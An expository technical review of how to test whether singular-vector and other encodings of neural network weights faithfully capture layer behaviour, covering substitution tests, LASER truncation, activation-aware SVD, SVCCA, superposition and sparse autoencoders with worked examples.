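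The MLP in block 3 writes a large vector to the first token, almost entirely within the last band. This vector makes the token an attention sink, which later heads attend to when there is nothing useful to copy. To check this explanation, Cancedda swapped the filtered parts of the stream between different texts instead of deleting them. The first token's vector is the same in every text, so the swap left the sink intact, and the sharp rise in loss caused by deletion disappeared. Filtering only the first token brought the rise back.

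A filter that kept the last band removed 25% of the directions after block 12 and raised the loss from 2.47 to 2.74. Cancedda describes such losses as low, but the increase is noticeable. Perplexity (the exponential of the loss, roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty) rises by 31%, from 11.8 to 15.5.

A test of a single transformer layer's encoding should therefore replace that layer's weight matrix and leave the residual stream unchanged. Projecting the stream tests the much stronger claim that no later layer depends on the removed directions.

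### How errors grow in later layers

Dittmer and colleagues proved that a ReLU cannot enlarge the error from truncation. GELU, the smoother function in GPT-2, can enlarge it slightly because its slope reaches about 1.13. The next weight matrix can enlarge the error by a factor of up to its largest singular value. Over several layers, the bound is the product of these factors, although real errors rarely line up with the most amplified direction at every layer.

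Dropping a direction with a small singular value can change the next layer's output a lot, even when the reconstruction error is small. Suppose that W = diag(10, 1) and x = (1, 1), so the output is (10, 1). Dropping the second component gives (10, 0), an error of about 1% of the squared length. But if a neuron in the next layer has weights 0.1 and 5, its output falls from 6 to 1, because it depends mostly on the second component.

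Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, compared two networks that classify CIFAR-10 images with dense layers. In the first, every layer learns. In the second, the first two layers keep their random starting weights, so the later layers have to use the outputs of those random layers. The first network reached 53.5% accuracy and the second reached 46%.

The researchers then removed components from the first two layers of each network until 80% of the sum of the singular values was gone. The fully trained network stayed at 50% accuracy, but the one with frozen layers fell to random guessing. Similar cuts can therefore have very different effects, depending on what the later layers have learned to use.

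### Running the test

A substitution test compares the original network's output distribution p with the altered network's distribution q. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) ln(p(y) / q(y))

The sum runs over the possible outputs y. The divergence is zero only if the distributions are identical. If the original network gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the altered one gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.23, although the same answer is most likely in both. A change from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51) changes the most likely answer, but the divergence is only 0.0008. Reporting how often the most likely answer changes is therefore useful as well.

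A reasonable procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the components with a fixed rule, or fit the choice on inputs that the test will not use.
2. Run the network with only those components, then run it again with only those components removed.
3. When removing a component, replace its coordinate with the average over many inputs.
4. Measure the divergence and the share of changed answers on new inputs, overall and for each class or type of input.
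5. Repeat the test with other subspaces of the same size.

Both runs in step 2 are necessary because networks often have backup components. If two components supply the same information, removing either one has no effect, which could make both seem unimportant. Keeping one and removing the other would show that one is enough.

Step 3 avoids a misleading result for components that are nearly constant. If a coordinate is always about 10, setting it to zero puts the layer in a state that never occurs in normal use. The resulting damage doesn't show that the component distinguishes one input from another.

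At least three comparisons are useful in step 5. Random subspaces show whether almost any κ directions would work. Components with the smallest singular values show whether ranking components by singular value matters. Directions fitted to the activations, such as principal components, show whether the weights are the best source of directions.

In VGG16's first dense layer, about 84% of the input dimensions lie in the null space of the weights, so random directions drawn from the whole input space would be an easy baseline to beat. Drawing them from the other 4,096 dimensions is fairer. Reporting how much of the layer's output each subspace preserves also helps, since subspaces of equal size can disturb the output by very different amounts.

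### Why accuracy on ten classes is weak evidence

Manovi's result that nine components preserve VGG8b's accuracy comes from a substitution test, but accuracy on ten classes is a weak measure of faithfulness. Suppose the activations of each class lie close to the class average. Projecting them onto any subspace that contains the ten averages leaves the averages unchanged and never moves an activation further from its class average. If the class boundaries are far enough from the averages, every prediction stays the same.

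A subspace built from the labels alone, with no SVD, could pass this test, and it could include any number of arbitrary extra directions. Passing therefore doesn't show that singular vectors are special. It also doesn't show that the encoding preserves the differences within a class that reliability scores depend on, such as which pictures of cats the network classifies with low confidence.

The KL divergence over all ten probabilities would be more sensitive to them. Plotting it against κ for singular vectors, random directions and principal components would also show whether the singular vectors need fewer dimensions than the other two.

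### Which components GPT-2 needs for a task

Ahmad and colleagues tested behaviour more directly by learning which components GPT2-small needs for three tasks:

- **Indirect object:** complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".
- **Greater-than:** complete "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13" with a later year.
- **Pronoun:** complete "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with "he".

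Each component gets a mask between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only the masks, to minimise the KL divergence from the original model plus a penalty on the sum of the masks. The penalty pushes the masks of components that the task doesn't need towards zero. Components with a mask above 0.01 count as kept.

| Task | Components kept | KL divergence | Same answer as original | Accuracy, masked / original |
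|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 8.7% | 0.21 | 77% | 70% / 79% |
| Greater-than | 4.8% | 0.23 | 33% | – |
| Pronoun | 3.2% | 0.13 | 86% | 75% / 77% |

The pronoun result is the strongest. For the greater-than task, the masked model gives the original answer only a third of the time, though that is a harsh measure when many years are correct. The divergences of 0.21 and 0.23 are also fairly large, about the same as in the example where a probability fell from 0.9 to 0.6.

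These percentages don't mean that the model could run on 3–9% of its components. In the OV and MLP matrices, a masked component still receives an activation, but from a slightly altered prompt that has a different answer. Its input is

m x + (1 − m) x_corrupt

A mask of zero removes a component completely only in the QK matrices. In the other matrices, anything the two prompts share, such as their sentence structure, can still pass through the masked components. The experiment finds the components that carry information that differs between the two prompts.

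Ahmad and colleagues write that their selection of components gives a much lower divergence than choosing those with the largest singular values or choosing at random, but they give no figures. The comparison also combines two effects, because their selection is fitted to the task and the alternatives are not. A fairer control would randomly rotate the singular vectors within each matrix's subspace and then learn masks for the rotated directions in the same way.

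### Testing descriptions by intervention

The same experiments show that a description can be right about which words a component pushes towards but wrong about when it does so. In one head of the last layer, the leading OV component has a singular value of 22.07 and pushes towards words such as "herself" and "her". From the weights alone, it looks like a feature for female subjects, but its average coordinate is nearly the same when the prompt calls for "he" (0.755) as when it calls for "she" (0.774). Because it pushes towards feminine words in both cases, it hardly helps to choose between the pronouns, and its mask is close to zero.

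A component with a mask of 1 in another head has a singular value of only 9.15, but its average coordinate changes from −0.273 to 0.652 between the two kinds of prompt. Multiplied by the singular value, the change is 8.5 for this component and 0.4 for the one with the larger singular value.

A component can also behave as described without being needed. In one head that matters for the greater-than task, the 26th QK component gives its highest score to the relevant year in 91% of prompts, but its mask is almost zero. It may be redundant, since two other components in the same head do this in nearly every prompt and have masks of 1.

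To test whether the gender components control the answer, Ahmad and colleagues replaced each coordinate with its average for the opposite gender. They also scaled the change by different factors. The table shows how often the model's pronoun switched gender.

| Size of the change | "He" to "she" | "She" to "he" |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 83.5% | 4.7% |
| Doubled | 100% | 67% |
| Five times | 100% | 100% |

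Ahmad and colleagues emphasise the complete reversals, but those require a change larger than the one that normally separates the two kinds of prompt. A change of the normal size is the better test of the description. It shows that the chosen components largely explain "he" predictions, but most "she" predictions stay the same after the swap.

The changes go directly into the final residual stream, so the experiment measures only the components' direct effect on the token scores, not their effect on later heads and MLPs. A large enough push along a direction that points towards "she" is bound to favour "she", so the amplified results add little to what the unembedding matrix already shows.

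A complete test of a description would also check whether it predicts the component's coordinate on new inputs, and repeat that check with descriptions of random directions. The CLIP study did part of this by removing components whose descriptions named backgrounds, which reduced errors caused by backgrounds.

### Dividing the matrix into tiles

*Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, from August 2026, examines whether the SVD of a whole matrix is the best source of directions. The method divides the columns of a weight matrix into tiles, usually 512 columns wide, and computes a separate SVD for each tile. The experiments cover all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google.

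The main measure is the share of the squared length of the layer's actual output that lies along each output direction. The paper averages this share over directions and tokens, then subtracts the share for random directions. For the MLP output matrix in layer 12, the average is 12.2% with tiles and 1.5% with the whole matrix. For the attention output matrix, it is 20.2% with tiles and 9.0% with the whole matrix. The paper concludes that a single SVD summarises the structure of these matrices poorly.

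The measure counts overlapping directions more than once, so it doesn't support that conclusion. With the default settings, tiling and the whole-matrix SVD each use 36 directions for the MLP matrix and eight for the attention matrix. Directions from one SVD are perpendicular, so their shares can add up to at most 100%, which limits the average to 2.8% for 36 directions and 12.5% for eight. The averages for tiling imply totals of about 440% for the MLP matrix and 160% for the attention matrix, which is possible only if many of the directions nearly coincide.

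By the same calculation, the whole-matrix directions together account for about 54% of the MLP's output and 72% of the attention output, which is good for such short encodings. A second experiment does correct for overlap by reconstructing each output from up to eight tiled directions, but it compares those directions only with random ones.

The paper also tests whether a direction's top tokens predict its effect. The test adds the direction to the residual stream and compares the change in token scores with the scores that the unembedding matrix assigns to the direction. The rank correlation for MLP directions is about zero in the earliest layers, between 0.15 and 0.54 in layers 9–12, and 0.91 in the last layer. The high value in the last layer is expected, since little happens between that layer and the unembedding matrix. The low values in the earliest layers support the earlier caution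 about using token lists to describe components in the first blocks.

The main result, that all 182 matrices pass, is less informative than these figures because a direction list can pass the token test with a correlation of 0.05, or with an average overlap equivalent to about two shared tokens between two lists of 20. The first six layers are exempt from this test. The software also tries several tile sizes and keeps the best passing trial. None of the experiments removes directions to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

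### When small singular values matter

Keeping only the leading components relies on the assumption that the rest matter less. *The Truth is in There* (Sharma, Ash and Misra, 2023) found that removing the rest from a weight matrix can even improve a model's accuracy. Its method, LASER, replaces a weight matrix with a low-rank version and searches for the layer, matrix and rank that work best. In GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, replacing one matrix this way raised accuracy on CounterFact, a set of factual questions, from 13.1% to 24.0%.

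Most of the gains came from truncating MLP matrices in later layers, while truncating those in early layers did harm. The gains were largest for facts that appear rarely in the training data. On questions that LASER corrected, the original model had often answered with a common word such as "the". When Sharma and colleagues kept only the small components, the model gave either common words or wrong answers of the right type. They suggest that the small components hold conflicting answers that override the correct one.

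*Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) describes the same shift from generic words to correct answers and notes that the best version often keeps less than a fifth of the maximum rank. *Low-Rank Tensor Approximation of Weights in Large Language Models* (2026) extends LASER and still treats the small components as less important or noisy.

Staats and colleagues found the opposite in Pythia. They divided each matrix's singular values into ten equal groups by size, removed one group from every matrix of a given type, and measured perplexity on text from books. Removing the largest values raised perplexity the most, as expected. But in the MLP matrices, removing the smallest tenth raised it more than removing groups from the middle.

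The shape of these matrices helps to explain this. In a large square matrix of random numbers, the singular values range from almost zero to twice a typical scale. In a random matrix four times as long as it is wide, like those in Pythia's MLPs, they range from 0.5 to 1.5 times that scale. Even the weakest direction starts with substantial amplification, so training can reduce a direction's influence by lowering its singular value. A low value can therefore result from training. Large activations can also make up for a small singular value, as in the earlier diag(3, 1) example.

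The two sets of results are compatible because they measure different things. LASER changes selected matrices, using the truncation that gives the best accuracy on one task. Staats and colleagues change every matrix of one type, without searching for a helpful truncation, and measure performance on ordinary text. LASER also made some measures worse. Truncating GPT-J's MLP input matrices raised perplexity on its training data from 4.8 to 5.0. On a task that involves identifying gender from biographies, accuracy rose from 70.9% to 97.5%, but the loss also rose, from 3.86 to 4.20.

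A faithfulness test should count a corrected answer as a failure, because the original model gave a different one. If truncation corrects more than a tenth of a model's answers, the truncated matrix doesn't reproduce the original model's behavior. An encoding that omits the small components could not explain why the original model gave a wrong answer such as "the".

Another explanation, from Staats and colleagues, is that small singular values matter mainly after fine-tuning (further training on a specific task). They fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to answer yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning hardly affected the final accuracy, but removing them afterwards reduced it sharply. The abstract of the later conference version of *Small Singular Values Matter* adds that the smallest tenth can be the third most influential part of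 the spectrum after fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning is probably only part of the explanation. Removing components before fine-tuning meant that the training could repair the damage, so the experiment doesn't show that those components had been unimportant. The small components of Pythia's MLP matrices also mattered without any fine-tuning.

*SMoA* (2026), which proposes a fine-tuning method, cites this work to argue against assuming that the discarded part of a matrix is negligible. Staats and colleagues warn that pruning could undo a model's alignment, but their experiment with yes-or-no questions doesn't test this. More immediately, a value of κ chosen for a pre-trained network needs testing again after fine-tuning, even if the leading components have barely changed.

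## Weight directions compared with directions learned from activations

A substitution test can compare any sets of directions. Singular value decomposition (SVD) of the weights finds directions from the weights alone, principal component analysis (PCA) uses only the activations, and activation-aware SVD uses both. All three methods order their directions, but each optimises a different objective.

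Weight SVD finds the rank-κ matrix closest to W, regardless of which activations the layer receives. PCA finds the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. The first κ of these directions give the best linear reconstruction of the activations from κ coordinates, whether or not those directions affect the layer's output. Activation-aware SVD finds the rank-κ matrix whose output on real activations is closest to the layer's output.

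Suppose that the layer from the earlier diag(3, 1) example also receives a third input, which it ignores. W then has rows (3, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the inputs are uncorrelated, with zero means and variances of 0.01, 4 and 25. If each method may keep only one direction, they all choose differently:

| Method | Score for each input | Scores | Choice | Output energy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight SVD | σ² | 9, 1, 0 | First input | 2% |
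| PCA | Variance | 0.01, 4, 25 | Third input | 0% |
| Activation-aware SVD | σ² × variance | 0.09, 4, 0 | Second input | 98% |

PCA picks an input that has no effect on the layer's output. Ranking the singular vectors of W by their average contribution to the output would find the same direction as activation-aware SVD, but only because the inputs are uncorrelated. If they were correlated, the best direction might not be a singular vector of W.

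### Deriving activation-aware SVD

Let C = E[xxᵀ] be the second-moment matrix of the activations, whose entries are the average products of pairs of inputs. Let C^{1/2} be the symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues that gives C when multiplied by itself. With D = W − Ŵ, the average squared error in the output is

E‖Wx − Ŵx‖² = tr(DCDᵀ) = ‖DC^{1/2}‖² = ‖WC^{1/2} − ŴC^{1/2}‖²

where tr adds up the diagonal entries. The last expression is the distance between two matrices, so the Eckart–Young theorem applies. The best choice is to compute the SVD of WC^{1/2} = UΣṼᵀ, keep the first κ components, and then undo the multiplication by C^{1/2}:

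Ŵ = U_κΣ_κṼ_κᵀC^{−1/2} = U_κU_κᵀW

The remaining error is the sum of the squared singular values of the dropped components. Sinha and Fleuret (2026) prove a more general version in *AA-SVD*, where W and Ŵ receive different inputs. Compression methods often replace C^{1/2} with a triangular matrix S that satisfies SSᵀ = C and gives the same Ŵ. *Zero Sum SVD* (2026) first adds a small multiple of the identity matrix to C for numerical stability.

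The columns of U are the eigenvectors of WCWᵀ, the second-moment matrix of the layer's outputs. Activation-aware SVD is therefore the same as PCA on the output Wx without subtracting the mean. The encoding is U_κᵀWx, and computing it doesn't require inverting C. For VGG16's first dense layer, the output's second-moment matrix has 8.4 million distinct entries, compared with 315 million for the input's.

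If C is the identity matrix, the method reduces to weight SVD. This is the assumption behind the Bologna group's derivation of the corevector.

Suppose, for example, that W = diag(2, 1) and the two inputs each have mean zero and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8. Keeping one direction from weight SVD loses 20% of the output energy, compared with 10% for the first principal component of the activations and 6% for activation-aware SVD.

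The better fit makes the coordinates harder to interpret. The two coordinates from activation-aware SVD are 1.84x₁ + 0.40x₂ and −0.80x₁ + 0.92x₂. Their input directions have a cosine similarity of −0.48, so moving x along one of them changes both coordinates. The coordinates are still uncorrelated over the sample, in the sense that their average product is zero. *SVD-Surgeon* (2026) notes that in compressed language models, too, the output directions stay perpendicular but the input directions do not.

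A large average output can also take up the first component, because C includes the mean. Subtracting the mean output before computing the directions avoids this.

### Results from language-model compression

Sinha and Fleuret directly compared the two kinds of SVD by using each to compress the language model LLaMA-7B. With both methods, they truncated the weight matrices of linear layers throughout the model to the same ranks. They estimated C from 256 samples of WikiText2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured perplexity on held-out text from the same collection.

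| Share of parameters kept | Perplexity, weight SVD | Perplexity, activation-aware SVD |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (original model) | 5.68 | 5.68 |
| 80% | about 20,000 | 7.89 |
| 60% | about 500,000 | 13.11 |

Keeping 80% of the parameters of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix leaves only 1,638 singular components, or 40%, because storing a rank-κ version of an m × n matrix as two factors takes κ(m + n) numbers. Even for such severe truncation, weight SVD does remarkably badly. For comparison, guessing uniformly among the 32,000 tokens in LLaMA's vocabulary would give a perplexity of 32,000.

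Much of this damage probably comes from truncating every layer at once, since each layer then receives inputs distorted by earlier truncations. Computing an encoding leaves the network unchanged, so errors cannot build up in this way. Plain truncation of a single layer can also be harmless, as when keeping nine components preserved VGG8b's accuracy. Still, the comparison shows that the largest singular values are a poor guide to what a language model's layers do with real text, so someone who examines only the leading weight components may be studying directions that contribute little.

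In *Cross-Layer Subspace Coupling for LLM Compression*, Khilar (2026) reduced the attention output matrices of Pythia 1.4B from 2,048 dimensions to 512 and compared how well weight error and output error predict perplexity. Across nine configurations, perplexity had a rank correlation of +0.97 with the error in the layers' outputs and −0.43 with the error in the weights. SVD-LLM, an activation-aware method, raised perplexity from 11.79 to 50.17. A method that shares directions between layers raised it to 159.14, although its weight error was 37% lower than that of the per-layer baseline.

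That baseline can't be an ordinary truncated SVD, because the Eckart–Young theorem shows that no other approximation of the same rank has a lower weight error. The negative correlation is therefore weak evidence against weight SVD itself. Output error doesn't always predict perplexity either. A second version of SVD-LLM had a lower output error than the first (1.79 × 10⁸ compared with 1.93 × 10⁸) but a higher perplexity (59.72 compared with 50.17). *Zero Sum SVD* argues that output error does not directly measure how truncation affects the model's loss, and it chooses components by their estimated effect on the loss instead.

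Activation-aware directions also depend on the sample. Sinha and Fleuret's full method retrains the compressed layers using WikiText2. When it kept 60% of the parameters, it raised perplexity by 47% on WikiText2, but by 158% and 199% on two other collections of text, C4 and PTB. Some of this difference may come from the texts themselves, but it would also occur if the compressed layers suited the sample better than other text. An encoding meant for unusual inputs could have the same problem.

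For an encoding that people will read, a reasonable compromise is to keep the singular vectors of W, which are perpendicular and don't depend on the sample, but rank them by their contribution on real activations. Activation-aware SVD is better for reproducing the layer's output with as few numbers as possible.

### SVCCA and singular pattern analysis

Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) has a similar name but a different purpose. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, introduced it to compare the representations in two layers, which can belong to different networks or to the same network at different stages of training. It works as follows:

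1. Run the same inputs through both networks and record each neuron's output for every input.
2. Compute the SVD of each layer's table of outputs, and keep enough directions to account for 99% of the variance.
3. Use canonical correlation analysis to find pairs of directions, one from each layer, whose coordinates correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs.
4. Average the correlations to get a single similarity score.

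The singular vectors in the second step come from activations, so this step is essentially PCA. A different set of inputs would give different directions even with the same weights. The third step is unaffected by any invertible linear transformation of either layer, so it can compare layers whose neurons have no natural correspondence.

Raghu and colleagues used the method to show that layers near the input generally reach their final form earlier in training than later layers do. They trained two networks on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights and found the directions that the networks shared. Projecting one 512-neuron layer onto the first 25 of these directions gave nearly the same accuracy as using the whole layer. Subsets of neurons, whether chosen at random or for high activation, had to be much larger to do as well. Using 100 neurons chosen to match the leading directions gave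 lower accuracy than using the first 20 directions, so those directions each involve several neurons.

This is good evidence that a short encoding can preserve a classifier's decisions, but it concerns directions that two trained networks share, so it doesn't show that the weights' singular vectors would work as well.

*Switched linear projections for neural network interpretability* (Szymanski, McCane and Atkinson, 2019) describes singular pattern analysis, which applies the SVD to a matrix that records how much each part of a single input contributes to each neuron in a layer. The resulting directions therefore change with every input.

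### More features than dimensions

Weight SVD, PCA and activation-aware SVD all share a limit on the number of directions they can return. A layer with n inputs has at most n perpendicular input directions, but a network may represent more than n features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, review the theory of this arrangement, called superposition. In the standard model, an activation is a sum of feature directions wᵢ, each multiplied by the feature's value fᵢ:

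x = Σᵢ fᵢwᵢ

If there are more features than dimensions, some of their directions must overlap. Projecting an activation onto one feature's direction then also picks up features whose directions overlap with it, which is called interference.

Three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart: w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, the activation is (1, 0). Its dot products with w₁, w₂ and w₃ are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU sets the negative products to zero, which recovers the feature values exactly. If the first two features are both active with a value of 1, the ReLU outputs are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which identifies the right features but halves their values. If all three are active with a value of 1, the activation is zero and the information is lost. Superposition therefore works best when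 few features are active at once.

Suppose a layer's weight matrix has these three directions as its rows, so that each neuron detects one feature. Both singular values are 1.22, so the SVD can return any perpendicular pair of directions in the plane. If it returns (1, 0) and (0, 1), the first coordinate responds to all three features and the second responds to two of them. The inputs that activate either component would look like a mixture of features, even though each neuron detects only one.

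Shi and colleagues report that a single linear map can read back every combination of active features only if the number of dimensions grows nearly with the square of the number of active features. Nonlinear methods that search for a sparse solution can succeed with a number of dimensions that grows almost linearly. An encoding made of dot products is a linear map, so it faces the stricter limit whichever directions it uses, including directions that aren't perpendicular as singular vectors must be.

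Superposition is mainly a problem for naming individual components. In the example, the two coordinates preserve the activation completely, and the three features appear as three separate points that a clustering method could label. Superposition therefore matters less for peepholes, which label clusters of whole encodings, provided that truncation hasn't removed the differences between features.

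A neuron that responds to several features does not prove that a network uses superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that a neuron can also respond to several features when the feature directions are perpendicular but rotated away from the neurons, and a perpendicular basis could then separate the features. An individual weight matrix may also depend on only a few features, and these may be nearly perpendicular, as Franco and colleagues found in their artificial model of an attention head.

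### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover overlapping features by learning more directions than the activation has dimensions. It is a small network, separate from the one under study, that computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is a learned direction, and each entry of z measures how strongly the corresponding feature is active. *Position* (2025), which argues for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, describes the standard form of training. It minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the entries of z:

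‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

The penalty pushes most entries to zero, and the user chooses its strength λ. Some versions instead allow only a fixed number of non-zero entries. For the three features above, an SAE with w₁, w₂ and w₃ as both its encoder rows and decoder columns would reconstruct the activation perfectly whenever only one feature is active. No perpendicular basis can give each of those features its own coordinate.

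Unlike a corevector, an SAE's encoding is usually longer than the activation, but most of its entries are zero. A few active features can therefore be easier to interpret than 50 non-zero coordinates along singular vectors. *Rethinking Contextualization* acknowledges this difference, noting that a singular vector may represent several concepts and that one concept may span several singular vectors.

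Training an SAE takes much more computation than finding the singular vectors of a weight matrix. An SAE with 16,384 features for 768-dimensional activations has about 25 million weights in its two matrices, and applying it to one activation vector takes about as many multiplications. Decomposing a 768 × 3,072 weight matrix takes a small multiple of 1.8 billion operations. Training the SAE would exceed that after at most a few thousand activation vectors, and it typically uses many millions.

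The reconstruction x̂ is also approximate, and the part of x it misses may affect the network's behaviour. The penalty itself causes error by shrinking the active entries of z. With one feature and a direction of length one, the best z is x − λ/2, so an input of 1 gives 0.9 when λ is 0.2. According to *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026), the interpretability of the features varies between training runs and set-ups. Shi and colleagues add that an SAE can split one feature of the network into several.

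High scores don't prove that an SAE has found the right features. In a test from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), described by Shi and colleagues, SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations. The random controls recommended earlier for singular vectors are therefore just as necessary for SAEs.

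An SAE also describes activations without showing how the weights produce them, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. A transcoder addresses this by using a sparse layer to predict an MLP's output from its input. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compared the two methods on a model built with known output directions. The transcoder's directions had an average cosine similarity to the known ones that was 52.6% higher than the SAE's. The choice of what to reconstruct therefore makes a large difference, even among methods that learn from activations.

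### Comparing singular vectors with learned features

In *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, Xue and Andrzejak make the most direct case for weight SVD over methods that learn directions from activations. They pair input and output directions from the MLP matrices of GPT-2 models and measure each pair's contribution to predictions. They report that this is orders of magnitude more efficient than methods that train an additional network, and it avoids that network's approximation error. But speed and exact reconstruction of the weights don't show that the individual directions match features better. *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD* also works directly with weights but explicitly does not claim to replace SAEs for discovering concepts.

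A more informative comparison would apply the tests of descriptions outlined earlier to singular vectors and SAE features from the same layer, with random directions as a control. In a model with known features, like the one in *Sparse Transformer*, researchers could also check the directions themselves against those features.

Directions derived from weights may still be useful under superposition if they don't have to be perpendicular. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) splits each weight matrix into a sum of rank-one parts that need not be perpendicular and can outnumber the matrix's rows and columns. In the three-feature example, such a method could return one part for each neuron, whereas the SVD can return only two components.

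Braun and colleagues' method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), trains the parts so that few of them matter for any given input. It also trains a second network to predict which parts matter. To check those predictions, it removes the supposedly unimportant parts in different combinations, including those chosen to cause the most damage, and penalises any change in the model's output. On a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, they report a better balance between sparsity and accurate reconstruction than transcoders achieved. The parts were about as interpretable as the transcoders' features, and VPD split features less often. But VPD requires data and extensive training, so it lacks the SVD's main practical advantages.

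Weight SVD finds directions without a sample of activations, which helps when the training data are private or when nobody knows which inputs would reveal a behaviour. The later steps, from standardising to testing, still require data. Weight SVD also gives the same directions each time, apart from arbitrary signs and mixing between directions with nearly equal singular values. Its components add up exactly to the original matrix, so a user can edit one singular value and know how the weights have changed, as *From Weights to Concepts* did with CLIP.

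| Purpose | Suitable basis | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Finding what a layer amplifies, or editing its weights | Weight SVD | Weights only |
| Reproducing a layer's output in as few numbers as possible | Activation-aware SVD | Weights and a representative sample |
| Summarising or reconstructing the activations themselves | PCA | A representative sample |
| Comparing two layers or networks | SVCCA | The same inputs for both |
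| Naming individual features in activations | SAE | A large sample and training |
| Explaining what an MLP computes | Transcoder | A large sample and training |
| Splitting weights into parts that may overlap | VPD | Weights, data and extensive training |
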